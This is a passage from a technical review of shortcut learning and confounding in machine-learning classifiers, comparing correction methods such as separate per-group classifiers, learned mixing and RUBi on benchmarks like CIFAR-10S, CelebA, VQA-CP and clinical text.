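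One reason is that AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. In the first section's example, the correct image term was S, and a model without the confounder learned 1.5 S. Both terms rank patients identically, so they have the same AUC on any test, reversed or not. But the second overstates the image's contribution by 50%, so a model that passed the benchmark would still mislead a doctor who wants to know how much a finding raises a patient's risk.

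Only Rao and colleagues included a model that received the confounder as an input, and they tested it only with the confounder's actual value, under conditions that favoured the alternatives. The reversed test in the 2026 benchmark would be even less favourable to such a model. In the benchmark's training data, the odds of effusion were 19 to 1 for one sex and 1 to 19 for the other. A model given each patient's actual sex would apply this difference to test data in which the pattern is reversed.

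None of these studies tried averaging over the confounder, which would be the fair comparison. Averaging might still do badly on the chest radiographs, because networks can read sex from them almost perfectly and part of the sex shortcut could stay in the image term. Rebalancing avoids this problem because sex no longer predicts effusion in the rebalanced data, so there is no effect of sex to split between the image and the extra input during training.

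## CIFAR-10S: a separate classifier for colour and for greyscale images

In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) tested a form of averaging on ordinary photographs. They gave a network one classifier for colour images and another for greyscale images, combined the two at test time, and compared this with plain training, resampling and adversarial removal.

CIFAR-10S is a skewed version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 5,000 training images per class. In five of the classes, 95% of the training images are in colour and 5% are in greyscale. In the other five, the proportions are reversed. Colour is the confounder, because a colour training image is 19 times as likely to belong to a given mostly-colour class as to a given mostly-greyscale one. The test set contains every test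 photograph in both colour and greyscale, so colour does not predict the class there.

After plain training on CIFAR-10S, a ResNet-18 network correctly classified 89.0% of the colour test images. The same architecture scored 93.0% on those images when every training image was grey. Turning images grey only discards information, so the four-point difference must come from the shortcut. The network trained on CIFAR-10S tended to assign colour images to one of the five classes whose training images were mostly in colour.

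### The strategies compared

| Strategy | Accuracy on colour images | Accuracy on grey images | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling | 89.2% | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Adversarial removal (better of two versions) | 84.6% | 83.5% | 0.094 |
| Joint classifier, corrected for frequency | 91.2% | 89.4% | 0.040 |
| Separate classifiers, only the matching one used | 89.2% | 88.7% | 0.069 |
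| Separate classifiers, scores added | 92.4% | 91.7% | 0.004 |

The bias score compares how many colour and grey test images the network assigns to each class. It is 0 if the two counts are equal for every class and 0.5 if each class receives only colour or only grey images.

Oversampling shows the network each class's 250 rare images about 19 times as often as the common ones, so it can memorise them. Randomly shifting and mirroring the images reduced this problem, and without these changes average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 79.2%.

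Adversarial removal, which penalises features that reveal the confounder, did worse than no correction. It reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing colour from greyscale images from 99.0% to 78.2%. Wang and colleagues also examined a network trained only on colour images, which had no skew to learn, and found that a linear classifier could still use its features to distinguish the two with 82% accuracy. Features useful for recognising objects apparently reveal colour anyway, so forcing the network to hide colour also harms recognition.

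The joint classifier has 20 outputs, one for each pair of class and colour, such as "colour cat" and "grey cat". At test time, Wang and colleagues divide each output by the frequency of its pair in the training data,

P(y, z | x) / P(y, z),

and then add the two results for each class y. A common pair makes up 9.5% of the training set and a rare one 0.5%, so the division raises rare pairs by a factor of 19 relative to common ones. Makar and colleagues' weights have the same ratio, but they apply during training. The correction raised average accuracy from 87.3% to 90.3%. Wang and colleagues had to average the predictions of five plain networks to get a similar result (90.0%).

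A joint classifier also has to learn the difference between a colour cat and a grey cat, which is irrelevant to the task. Separate classifiers avoid this. They share a backbone, but each has its own last layer with ten outputs, trained only on images of its own colour type. The colour classifier trains only on colour images, so the presence of colour cannot help it tell the classes apart.

### Adding the scores

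The colour classifier still learns how common each class is among colour images, which is 19% for a mostly-colour class and 1% for a mostly-grey one. The grey classifier learns the reverse. To combine them, Wang and colleagues choose the class y with the highest total score,

s(y, colour, x) + s(y, grey, x),

where s(y, z, x) is the score that the classifier for colour type z gives to class y. A classifier's score is the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant that is the same for every class. Adding scores therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities, and the chosen class is the one with the highest

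√( P(y | x, colour) × P(y | x, grey) ).

This is the geometric mean of the two probabilities. Averaging over the confounder, as the first section defined it, would use the ordinary mean, with each colour type weighted one half. Both rules treat every image the same way, whether in colour or greyscale. Wang and colleagues prefer adding scores because separately trained classifiers often produce probabilities that are not comparable.

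Suppose that ships are mostly in colour and trucks mostly grey, and that the content of a photograph gives odds of 4 to 1 for "truck". The colour classifier combines these with its 19-to-1 odds for ships and gets 19 to 4 for "ship". The grey classifier has 19-to-1 odds for trucks instead, so it gets 76 to 1 for "truck". Multiplying the two classifiers' odds gives 16 to 1 for "truck", because the factors of 19 cancel.

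They cancel exactly only because every class is equally lopsided. If one class were 70% grey instead of 95%, the total would favour it, since 0.7 × 0.3 is more than four times 0.95 × 0.05. On real data, a developer would first have to correct each classifier for class frequency.

Using only the classifier that matches the image is equivalent to entering the confounder's actual value. Even with the frequency correction, this scored 89.2% on colour images, little better than plain training. The colour classifier had trained on only 250 images of each mostly-grey class, while the grey classifier had trained on 4,750, and adding their scores makes use of both.

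But adding the scores also requires the grey classifier to classify colour images, which it never trained on. This works here because a network trained only on grey images recognises colour ones well, but it may work less well for groups that look very different. Training also doesn't prevent the colour classifier's bias towards ships from depending on the image's visible colour. If the grey classifier's opposite bias depended on greyness, which colour images lack, the two biases would not cancel. The bias score of 0.004 suggests that this hardly happened.

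### The remaining gap

A network trained on the original CIFAR-10, with every image in colour, recognised 95.1% of the colour test images. This is 2.1 points above the grey-only network's 93.0%, and the difference comes from using colour as legitimate evidence. The separate classifiers reached 92.4%, still slightly below the grey-only network and 2.7 points below the network trained in colour.

A developer who cared only about accuracy on this benchmark would therefore do better to convert all the training images to greyscale. Colour is an unusual confounder because software can remove it from an image exactly, which no filter can do for age in a brain scan.

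The shortcut may not account for all of the 2.7 points. The colour-only network trained on 50,000 colour images, whereas CIFAR-10S has only 25,000 colour images, with 250 in each of the mostly-grey classes. A network trained on an even mixture of colour and grey images would be a fairer reference.

### Other confounders, and faces

Separate classifiers also helped when Wang and colleagues replaced greyscale conversion with other changes. Average accuracy rose from 89.2% to 93.0% when the confounder was cropping, and from 73.7% to 79.9% when it was a reduction to a quarter of the resolution. In a third test, the confounder was whether an image came from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, another photograph collection, and accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.5%. Oversampling scored only 78.6% in that test, because the network memorised the few ImageNet pictures that it saw repeatedly.

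The researchers then tested the methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The networks had to recognise attributes such as smiling, and the confounder was gender. On average, 80% of the people with a given attribute were of one gender. The researchers measured mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks images with an attribute above those without it, and weighted it so that men and women with the attribute counted equally. Plain training scored 74.7 and adversarial removal 71.9. Separate classifiers for each gender scored 76.3 when their outputs were added and 73.8 when only the classifier for the person's own gender was used.

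The gains were largest for the attributes most skewed towards one gender. Separate classifiers improved results for every attribute where more than 80% of the positive examples were of one gender. When the imbalance was milder, they sometimes made results worse because each classifier had fewer examples to learn from.

Oversampling did even better, at 77.6. So the abstract's claim that separate classifiers outperform all other methods holds for CIFAR-10S but not for the faces. Wang and colleagues explain that oversampling works well when the dataset is large, the skew is mild and the groups look similar. Müller and Berens found a similar result for effusion.

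### Training on 5% of the data

Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021), in *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, repeated the test with 2,500 of the 50,000 training images and the same skew.

| Accuracy on colour images | All training data | 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 89.0% | 41.04% |
| Separate classifiers, scores added | 92.4% | 59.25% |
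| Trained on grey images only | 93.0% | 65.57% |
| Trained on colour images only | 95.1% | 66.53% |

The bias score of the separate classifiers rose from 0.004 to 0.027, an increase of 575%. Mazumder and colleagues conclude that bias correction becomes much less effective when data are scarce.

These figures make the method look worse than it is. The grey-only network, which had no colour shortcut to learn, also lost 27 points. Separate classifiers closed 85% of the gap between plain training and the grey-only network with all the data, and 74% with 5% of the data. The percentage increase in the bias score is so large because the original score was close to zero, and 0.027 is still well below the 0.074 that plain training gave with all the data. Separate classifiers remained the best of the existing methods, with an average accuracy of 58.8% over both test sets, against 51.7% for oversampling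 and 41.4% for the joint classifier.

Still, splitting by the confounder means that each last layer learns only from its own group, though all the images train the backbone. In the small dataset, the colour classifier had 12 or 13 examples of each mostly-grey class from which to set a weight for each of the network's 512 features. An additive model, like the one Pfeuffer and colleagues use, would share those weights between colour and grey images and add only a small adjustment to each class for colour. Separate classifiers need more weights, but they allow the image's contribution to vary with the value of the confounder.

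Mazumder and colleagues reduced the problem by improving the shared backbone. They trained it to also produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image, then trained a second network to match the first one's outputs. With both steps, the separate classifiers reached 66.42% on colour images, slightly above the grey-only network, which was trained without either step. On 5% of the CelebA faces, separate classifiers without these steps gained only 0.4 points over plain training, compared with 1.6 on the full dataset.

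### Continuous confounders and confounders with many values

Wang and colleagues left open how to handle a continuous confounder. The usual approach is to divide it into bands, but it still varies within each band. If patients' ages are spread evenly over 40 years, two equal bands leave a quarter of the variance in age within the bands, and four leave a sixteenth. Doubling the number of bands also halves the data for each classifier.

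Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, tried separate classifiers for four age bands in a network that detects high blood pressure from photographs of the retina. This raised the AUC in the worst band from 0.55 to 0.60 but slightly lowered overall performance. The gain is uncertain because the result for the worst band varied by about 0.05 between runs of the uncorrected network. The oldest band had only 2.5% of the images.

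They also tried one classifier per assessment centre, which made almost no difference. At every centre, between 69% and 80% of the images came from people with high blood pressure, so the centre was a weak predictor of the diagnosis and there was little confounding to correct.

Coarse groups can also hide a problem from the developer. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) measured how much a network's sensitivity differed between skin tones. For one network, the gap between the best and worst groups was 26.0 percentage points with three groups and 35.3 with six. Part of that increase is automatic, because subdividing groups can never narrow the gap.

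Choosing the wrong variable is worse than choosing coarse bands. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of chest radiographs in which the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. A network that relied on pacemakers would perform differently for men and women. Training one classifier per sex would not remove the shortcut, because pacemakers would still predict the diagnosis within each sex and both classifiers could rely on them. Across four correction methods, including separate classifiers, they found that some groupings gave worse results than no correction.

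### Comparisons with newer methods

*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, found none significantly better than plain training. The more favourable results for separate classifiers come from datasets with a strong, deliberate skew. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on three such datasets by worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on the combination of class and confounder it handles worst.

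| Worst-group accuracy | Faces (hair colour, with gender as confounder) | Birds (with background as confounder) | Cars (with background and a nearby object as confounders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| BAdd | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| Best of the 12 methods | 89.0% | 95.9% | 86.1% |

Separate classifiers came first for cars, where several other methods failed, and tied for third for faces. For birds, seven methods did better, including four that do not use the recorded confounder. The comparison does not report plain training on these datasets, so it doesn't show how much any method helped. Tuning also matters a lot. GroupDRO, a well-known method, scored 66% for birds here but 91% in an earlier comparison by the same researchers.

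Most of these papers call separate classifiers "domain-independent", but they use different rules at test time. *VB-Mitigator* describes using only the classifier for the image's own group, and *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* uses whichever classifier gives the highest score. Wang and colleagues found that adding the classifiers' scores worked better than either rule on faces, so later comparisons may understate how well the original method can perform.

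*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024), the closest competitor in the table, supplies the confounder without splitting the data. It adds a list of features b, which represents the confounder, to the backbone's own features h, and trains a single last layer on h + b. Because b already accounts for the shortcut, the backbone gains little by learning it too. After training, BAdd drops b and refits the last layer on h alone. When trained on handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit in 99.9% of images, it reached 91.7% accuracy on test images without that correlation, compared with 11.8% for plain training.

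Concatenating b with h instead of adding them gave only 36.5%. The paper attributes this to the model's reliance on b, which hurts performance once colours are random. This suggests that this version still received b at test time. If so, part of the difference comes from giving the model the confounder's actual value when it is no longer associated with the label.

Five confounders with two values each would need 32 classifiers if every combination had its own, and some combinations might have no images. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) instead trains a separate small network to recognise each known confounder and mixes the features from all of these networks into the main network's features during training. Five confounders then need five extra networks, and every image trains the same final classifier.

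## Visual question answering: modelling the language shortcut separately

BAdd uses a separate component for the confounder during training and removes it afterwards. Two papers from 2019 had already used this idea in *visual question answering* (VQA), the task of answering a written question about a picture. The shortcut there comes from the question. Most bananas are yellow, so a model asked "What colour is the banana?" can answer "yellow" without using the picture.

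Removal methods are poorly suited to this confounder. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) points out that features like these are essential to the task, so a model cannot simply ignore them. A model needs the question to determine what to look for in the image.

### Answering without the image

The standard dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million examples. Its designers paired each question with two similar photographs that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image should get at least one of each pair wrong. Perfect pairing would limit such a model to about 50% accuracy. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette et al., 2019) reports that a model given only the questions still reaches about 44%.

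The ordinary test set doesn't expose this shortcut, because its answers are distributed like those in the training set. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) therefore rearranged the data into VQA-CP, short for "changing priors". It grouped the questions by their first few words and their answer, then put each group into either the training set or the test set. For example, "What colour is the…" questions answered "white" may go into the training set and those answered "black" into the test set. The most common answer to "What sport…" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

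This is a confounding shift with the question type as Z. The kinds of photographs stay the same, and only the association between question type and answer changes. The best model that Agrawal and colleagues tried scored 59.7% when trained and tested on VQA v2, but 36.3% on VQA-CP v2. A question-only model's score fell from 43.0% to 16.0%.

### Training on top of a question-only model

Clark and colleagues deal with the shortcut in five steps:

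1. Train a small model to predict the answer from the question type alone. The type is one of 65 opening phrases, such as "What color is". For each possible answer, this model returns a probability b. Freeze it.
2. Give the main model the image and the full question, and let it return its own probabilities p.
3. Combine the two:

   p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

This multiplies p and b for each answer, then rescales the products to sum to 1.
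4. Calculate the training error from p̂, and use it to update only the main model.
5. At test time, discard b and answer with p.

With the usual cross-entropy error, each training example pushes the main model's score for an answer by t − p̂, where t is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Suppose 100 photographs come with the question about the banana's colour, 80 of the bananas are yellow and 20 are green, and these are the only two possible answers. The question-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

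| Push on the score for "yellow" | Main model alone | With the question-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Each yellow banana | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Each green banana | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| All 100 photographs | +30 | 0 |

Trained alone, the main model moves towards "yellow" for every banana. With the question-only model, the easily guessed examples count for less and the surprising ones for more, and the pushes cancel. The main model can then reduce its error only by raising "yellow" for yellow bananas and lowering it for green ones, which requires the image. (On VQA, Clark and colleagues treat each answer as a separate yes-or-no problem, so the exact numbers differ.)

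The sum of logarithms resembles the additive model that Pfeuffer and colleagues use for yes-or-no outcomes, with one term for the confounder and one for everything else. But here the confounder's term is fitted first, so it accounts for everything that the confounder can predict. In the first section's worked example, where Y = S + Z, a model fitted on Z alone gives 1.5 Z. Fitting S to the remainder then gives 0.75 S instead of S, so the image term is too small.

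The formula is correct under a different assumption, stated by Clark and colleagues, that the shortcut features and the rest of the input are independent once the answer is known. The assumption is plausible for turtles, since a sea turtle has flippers wherever it is photographed. It fails in the worked example, because Y and Z together determine S.

### Learned mixing and RUBi

It also seems to fail for VQA. The plain formula scored 39.9% on VQA-CP, hardly more than the 39.2% of ordinary training.

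Clark and colleagues demonstrate a likely reason with a text experiment, in which a model classifies the relation between two sentences into one of three classes. They added a word that usually indicated the class, and a second marker that showed when the word was random. The shortcut model saw only the first word. The main model learned to use the marker to subtract the shortcut model's contribution when the word was random. It kept doing this after the shortcut model was removed, so it gave the class indicated by a random word an average probability of 22.5%, when a neutral model would have given it 33%.

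*Learned mixing* lets the main model decide how much the shortcut counts for each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b).

The main model calculates the weight g(x), which is never negative, from its own last hidden layer. The weight was 4.65 for the question "Is this a black bear?", where "no" is a good guess, and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" makes no sense. Learned mixing raised the 22.5% in the text experiment to 34.5%, close to neutral, and raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.7%.

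Training can also push g close to zero, so that the main model learns the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty that is high when the weighted shortcut term gives all answers the same score. Accuracy rose to 52.1%, but they tuned the penalty's strength on the test set, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

RUBi trains the question-only branch and the main model together. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers during training. In an illustration by Cadene and colleagues, this lowers the error on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. They remove the branch after training. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 38.5% to 47.1%, compared with 42.1% from resampling the data to make all answers equally common within each question type.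 Adding the branch's output instead of multiplying by it lowered performance considerably, which is consistent with the weak result of the plain formula.

### Discarding the shortcut term or averaging over it

Averaging over the confounder makes little sense for a question. When the model is given a question about a colour, averaging over other question types would mix in answers to "How many…?"

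For other confounders, discarding the confounder's term and averaging over its values give different probabilities. Suppose an animal's shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for "sea turtle", the location term multiplies those odds by 9 at sea and divides them by 9 on land, and half of all photographs are taken in each place. Discarding the location term leaves the odds at 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Averaging over the two locations gives 0.61, the mean of 0.96 (27 to 1) at sea and 0.25 (1 to 3) on land.

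If location is no longer related to species, 0.75 is correct and 0.61 is too low. Averaging is correct when the confounder affects the outcome, as age may affect a disease. If the odds of disease for people with a given scan are 27 to 1 when they are old and 1 to 3 when they are young, and half of them are old, then 61% of them have the disease. Both rules favour the same answer when, as here, there are two possible answers and the values of Z are equally common.

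Discarding the term, like averaging, can lower accuracy when nothing changes between training and use. On VQA v2, where the shortcut still works in the test, RUBi lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.2%. A developer who knew the new answer frequencies could do better by replacing b with them. VQA-CP accidentally makes this possible because its test frequencies are easy to predict from the training ones.

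### Reversed answer frequencies

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) shows that the answer frequencies for each question type in the VQA-CP test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. If most answers to a type of question are "yes" in training, most are "no" in the test. A model can therefore gain test accuracy by avoiding the common training answers, without using the image any better.

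To demonstrate this, they guessed at random, choosing each answer with a probability inversely proportional to its training frequency. The table compares these guesses with learned mixing and RUBi, both applied to the same widely used VQA architecture. (Their figures for learned mixing differ from Clark and colleagues' by about 0.1 points.)

| Accuracy on VQA-CP (%) | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
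|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.7 | 42.3 | 11.9 | 46.1 |
| Learned mixing | 48.8 | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 |
| Learned mixing with penalty | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| RUBi | 44.2 | 67.1 | 17.5 | 39.6 |
| Inverted random guessing | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |

On yes/no and number questions, guessing without seeing the image or most of the question beat every published method. Almost all the improvement from learned mixing and RUBi also came from these questions. On other questions, such as "What sport is this?", where guessing fails, learned mixing barely changed accuracy and RUBi lowered it by 6 points. With Cadene and colleagues' own architecture, accuracy on these other questions stayed at 43.2% when RUBi was added.

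Teney and colleagues criticise two common practices that hid the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. Researchers also measured ordinary accuracy after retraining on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common and avoiding the usual answer barely lowers the score. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 questions from VQA-CP's training set. They then tested their own penalty, which discourages the model from answering correctly when a random image replaces the real one. It scored 55.4% on VQA-CP, above every published method they listed, but accuracy on the held-out questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. When they retrained on VQA v2, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

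The published gains could still be genuine. The ordinary model answered yes/no questions worse than a coin flip, so a method that only neutralised the question's influence would improve on it. RUBi's 67% is also below the roughly 78% that ordinary models reach on yes/no questions in VQA v2, so RUBi could have reached it by using the image. But overcorrection, as in the text experiment, would also raise the score, and the test can't distinguish overcorrection from use of the image. For example, Cadene and colleagues report that RUBi answered "no" to 80% of the "Is this person skiing?" questions, although most training answers were "yes". They take this as a sign of reduced bias, but a model that had just learned to avoid "yes" would also answer "no".

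Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods only on questions other than yes/no and number questions. When they trained and tested on those alone, their random-image penalty gained 2.0 points on VQA-CP and lost 2.3 on the held-out questions. Three published methods that do not rely on a question-only model gained between 1.4 and 4.7 points.

### Shortcuts that combine the question and the image

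Three of RUBi's developers then worked with Teney on a test that needs no artificial reversal. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) automatically searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict an answer from words in the question and objects that a detector found in the photograph. Under one rule, the answer is "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. This was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched. It fails when someone asks what sport the field in the background is for, and the answer is soccer.

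They kept rules that matched about eight or more examples and were right at least 30% of the time. This left 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combined words with objects. They then collected the validation examples on which such rules give the wrong answer. Existing methods for reducing bias often lowered overall accuracy without significantly improving accuracy on these counterexamples.

This is to be expected from methods like RUBi, because a question-only model can't represent the racket rule, so nothing stops the main model from learning it. A developer could also give the shortcut model the detected objects. But a racket is usually good evidence of tennis, and if the shortcut model fully accounted for that link, training would do less to make the main model recognise rackets.

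### Testing current models without the image

Current multimodal language models are trained on far more varied data than VQA v2, and answering questions about images is only one of their many tasks. Recent work on their shortcuts concentrates on detection. The most common test is to ask the same questions without the image, much as researchers blacked out the lungs in chest radiographs.

Many benchmarks can be partly solved without the image. *MMGist* (2026) sampled eight answers to each question without its image and found 66.7% accuracy on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports that removing the visual evidence lowered proprietary models' accuracy by 21 points on average, to 51.5%, compared with 25.9% for chance. Gemini-3-Pro scored 64.0%.

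These scores can come from knowledge, from wording that gives the answer away, or from patterns in the answers, which are closest to the shortcut in VQA v2. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from 13 tasks and tested three models. Many of the scores that persisted without images came from a model always giving the same answer, which happened to be a frequent one.

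*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) uses a question-only model to separate learnable patterns from knowledge. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text of some of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every question had been tested. Any improvement over the model before this training must come from patterns in the questions and answers. Accuracy rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both of which have questions built from templates. Training helped little on MMMU, even though GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, so most of the accuracy models reach on MMMU without images probably reflects general knowledge. The same procedure gives each question a score for how easy it is to guess. The researchers used these scores to choose questions to remove from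 VSI-Bench, which lowered a trained model's accuracy without the images from 44.7% to 32.0%.

Repeating the test helps rule out luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without images passed 67 of 522 visual reasoning tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only 4 of them all three times. If all 67 had been questions with two equally likely answers, the model would have passed about 10 of them every time by chance, so there is little sign of a stable shortcut. One exception is a question that asks which recent physical process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, because the wording already points to a flood.

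*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, also includes the reverse test, in which the model receives the image and any answer options but no question. This detects correct options that can be identified without the question.

A high score without the image shows that a question is guessable, but not that a model guesses when it has the image, just as a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe decodes. Comparing results with and without the image can also mislead if other settings differ. *The Cost of Language* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 questions where the paper's method had corrected a model's answer. Gemini agreed with the corrected answer in 93.7% of cases with the image and 48.1% without it. But the two runs used different reasoning settings and output limits, so the paper doesn't attribute the whole gap to the image. A separate comparison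 using blank images was inconclusive.

### Objects and their usual surroundings

Removing the whole image cannot reveal shortcuts within it, such as the racket. *SpurLens* (2025) searches for these automatically. For a given object, it compares a model's accuracy on images with and without each suspected cue, and ranks the cues by the difference. It also tests the model on images that don't contain the object. For LLaVA, the most influential cue for "bird" was a feeder, and the model reported a bird in a picture that showed only the feeder. On two large photograph collections, models reported absent objects significantly more often when such cues were present.

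Images with and without a feeder may also differ in distance or lighting, so editing the feeder out of the same image would be more convincing, as with pacemakers in chest radiographs.

### When the shortcut is always right

Learned mixing and RUBi depend on examples that contradict the shortcut, such as the 20 green bananas. If every banana in the training set were yellow, the question-only model would give "yellow" a probability of 1. The combined prediction would then always be right, so the main model would receive zero gradient from those examples and learn nothing from them.

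*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for models that generate sound for a video. The event e, such as a cup hitting the floor, and the scene s, such as the distance to the event, determine the sound. The video also shows an appearance n, such as colour, which does not affect the sound. Let μ(e, s) be the average sound of an event in a scene. A model that has learned the right relation predicts μ(e, s).

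Now suppose that every event in the training data has its own unique appearance. The event can then be written as a function of appearance, e = h(n), and a model can predict μ(h(n), s) instead. The proof follows in two steps:

1. In training, h(n) always equals e, so the two models make identical predictions and have identical errors. No amount of such data can favour the right one.
2. If appearance later becomes independent of the event, h(n) is some unrelated event e′. The shortcut model's mean squared error then exceeds the other's by the average of ‖μ(e′, s) − μ(e, s)‖².

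Xu and colleagues then simulated eight events and eight appearances, with the appearance easier to read than the event. They varied how reliably the two matched in training and tested the models on data where event and appearance were unrelated.

| Test error after | Confounding of 0.80 | Confounding of 0.95 | Confounding of 0.99 | Confounding of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 training steps | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
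| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

They conclude that more training helps at strengths up to 0.95 and entrenches the shortcut at 1. Their figures show that it also helps at 0.99, where the error fell by a factor of 35. A developer who stopped after 400 steps at 0.99 would have seen a serious shortcut that further training would have removed. At a strength of 1, a network 400 times larger did no better.

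The proof shows that the training data cannot rule out the shortcut, but a network may still not learn it. When Xu and colleagues made the event easier to read, the test error under perfect confounding fell from 0.263 to 0.003.

Their remedy is to change the appearance in the training videos and require the predicted sound to stay the same, which supplies the missing counterexamples. In one test, a model had to produce a different tone for each handwritten digit, and each digit had its own colour in training. After the colours changed, an ordinary model produced the right tone for 16% of the digits, compared with 93% for a model trained with recolouring (chance is 10%). However, the developer has to know what to recolour. In a simulation with four appearance features that each identified the event perfectly, changing three of them left the shortcut in place.

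Xu and colleagues also tested MMAudio, an existing video-to-audio generator, on 24 real videos. Converting a video to greyscale changed the type of sound in 62% of cases, compared with 22% for a barely visible change in brightness. This could reflect a colour shortcut, but MMAudio may just be sensitive to any large change in its input, since random noise of the same magnitude altered the sound in 60% of cases. Further training with recoloured videos reduced its sensitivity to greyscale from 71% to 54% on a smaller set of videos. It also reduced sensitivity to noise, from 83% to 71%, and to reversed playback, from 58% to 43%, although reversing the motion can legitimately change the sound.

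## When the confounder was not recorded: predicted, noisy and inferred substitutes

A developer may know that a variable is a confounder but have no record of its values. Tweets don't include their authors' gender, and a hospital's image archive may leave out smoking or income. One option is to predict the missing variable with a second model and supply the prediction. Landeiro and Culotta tested this on text. Their 2016 method averaged over a known confounder, and *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) replaced the known values with predicted ones.

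### Averaging over a known confounder

Landeiro and Culotta's main task in 2016 was to predict from a user's tweets whether the user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They collected 6,000 users, equally divided among the four combinations of city and gender, and sampled from them so that the association between city and gender differed between training and testing. They had inferred gender from profile names using census data, so even the values treated as known were estimates.

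The procedure has four steps:

1. Represent each user by a list of zeros and ones that records which words the user has tweeted.
2. Append two more features, one per gender. Set the one for the user's gender to a number v and the other to 0.
3. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the square of each coefficient.
4. For a new user, average the predictions over the two genders, as in the first section.

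The number v controls the strength of the correction. With v = 10 instead of 1, a gender coefficient one tenth as large has the same effect on the prediction, so the penalty for using gender falls to a hundredth. The regression then puts more weight on the gender features and less on the many words that correlate with gender. When 90% of the New Yorkers in training were men, the coefficients of words like "makeup" and "bestie" fell almost to zero, while those of "brooklyn" and "dodgers" shrank only partly. Under the largest shifts, accuracy was about 15 points higher with v = 10 than with v = 1.

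Subsampling did equally well under those shifts. On film reviews, with horror as the confounding genre, it did about ten points worse than the other methods, because there were few horror films and balancing the data meant discarding most of the rest.

In a third task, a classifier labeled Canadian members of parliament as Liberal or Conservative from their speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. The Liberals governed in the training parliament and the Conservatives in the test parliament. When only five members from the new parliament were added to the training data, subsampling beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Averaging overtook subsampling once there were 58. Because party and government membership were perfectly associated in the original training data, the regression could not separate them until some counterexamples were added.

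### Clinical notes from two institutions

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* applied the same procedure in 2023 to 4,405 clinical notes, with the institution as a recorded confounder. The classifier was trained to detect mentions of current or past drug abuse. Such mentions appeared in 41.1% of the notes from pain patients at the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database. The researchers set these rates to 50% and 20% in training and varied them in testing. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that suits tasks with few positives.

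Averaging gained 0.02 to 0.04 with word lists as input when positive notes shifted strongly towards intensive care, but lost 0.01 to 0.02 when they shifted further towards Washington. The paper does not explain this asymmetry, but it is to be expected, because a Washington note was already 2.5 times as likely to be positive in training. If that ratio rises, the institution predicts the label even better, which helps a model that can infer the institution from the wording.

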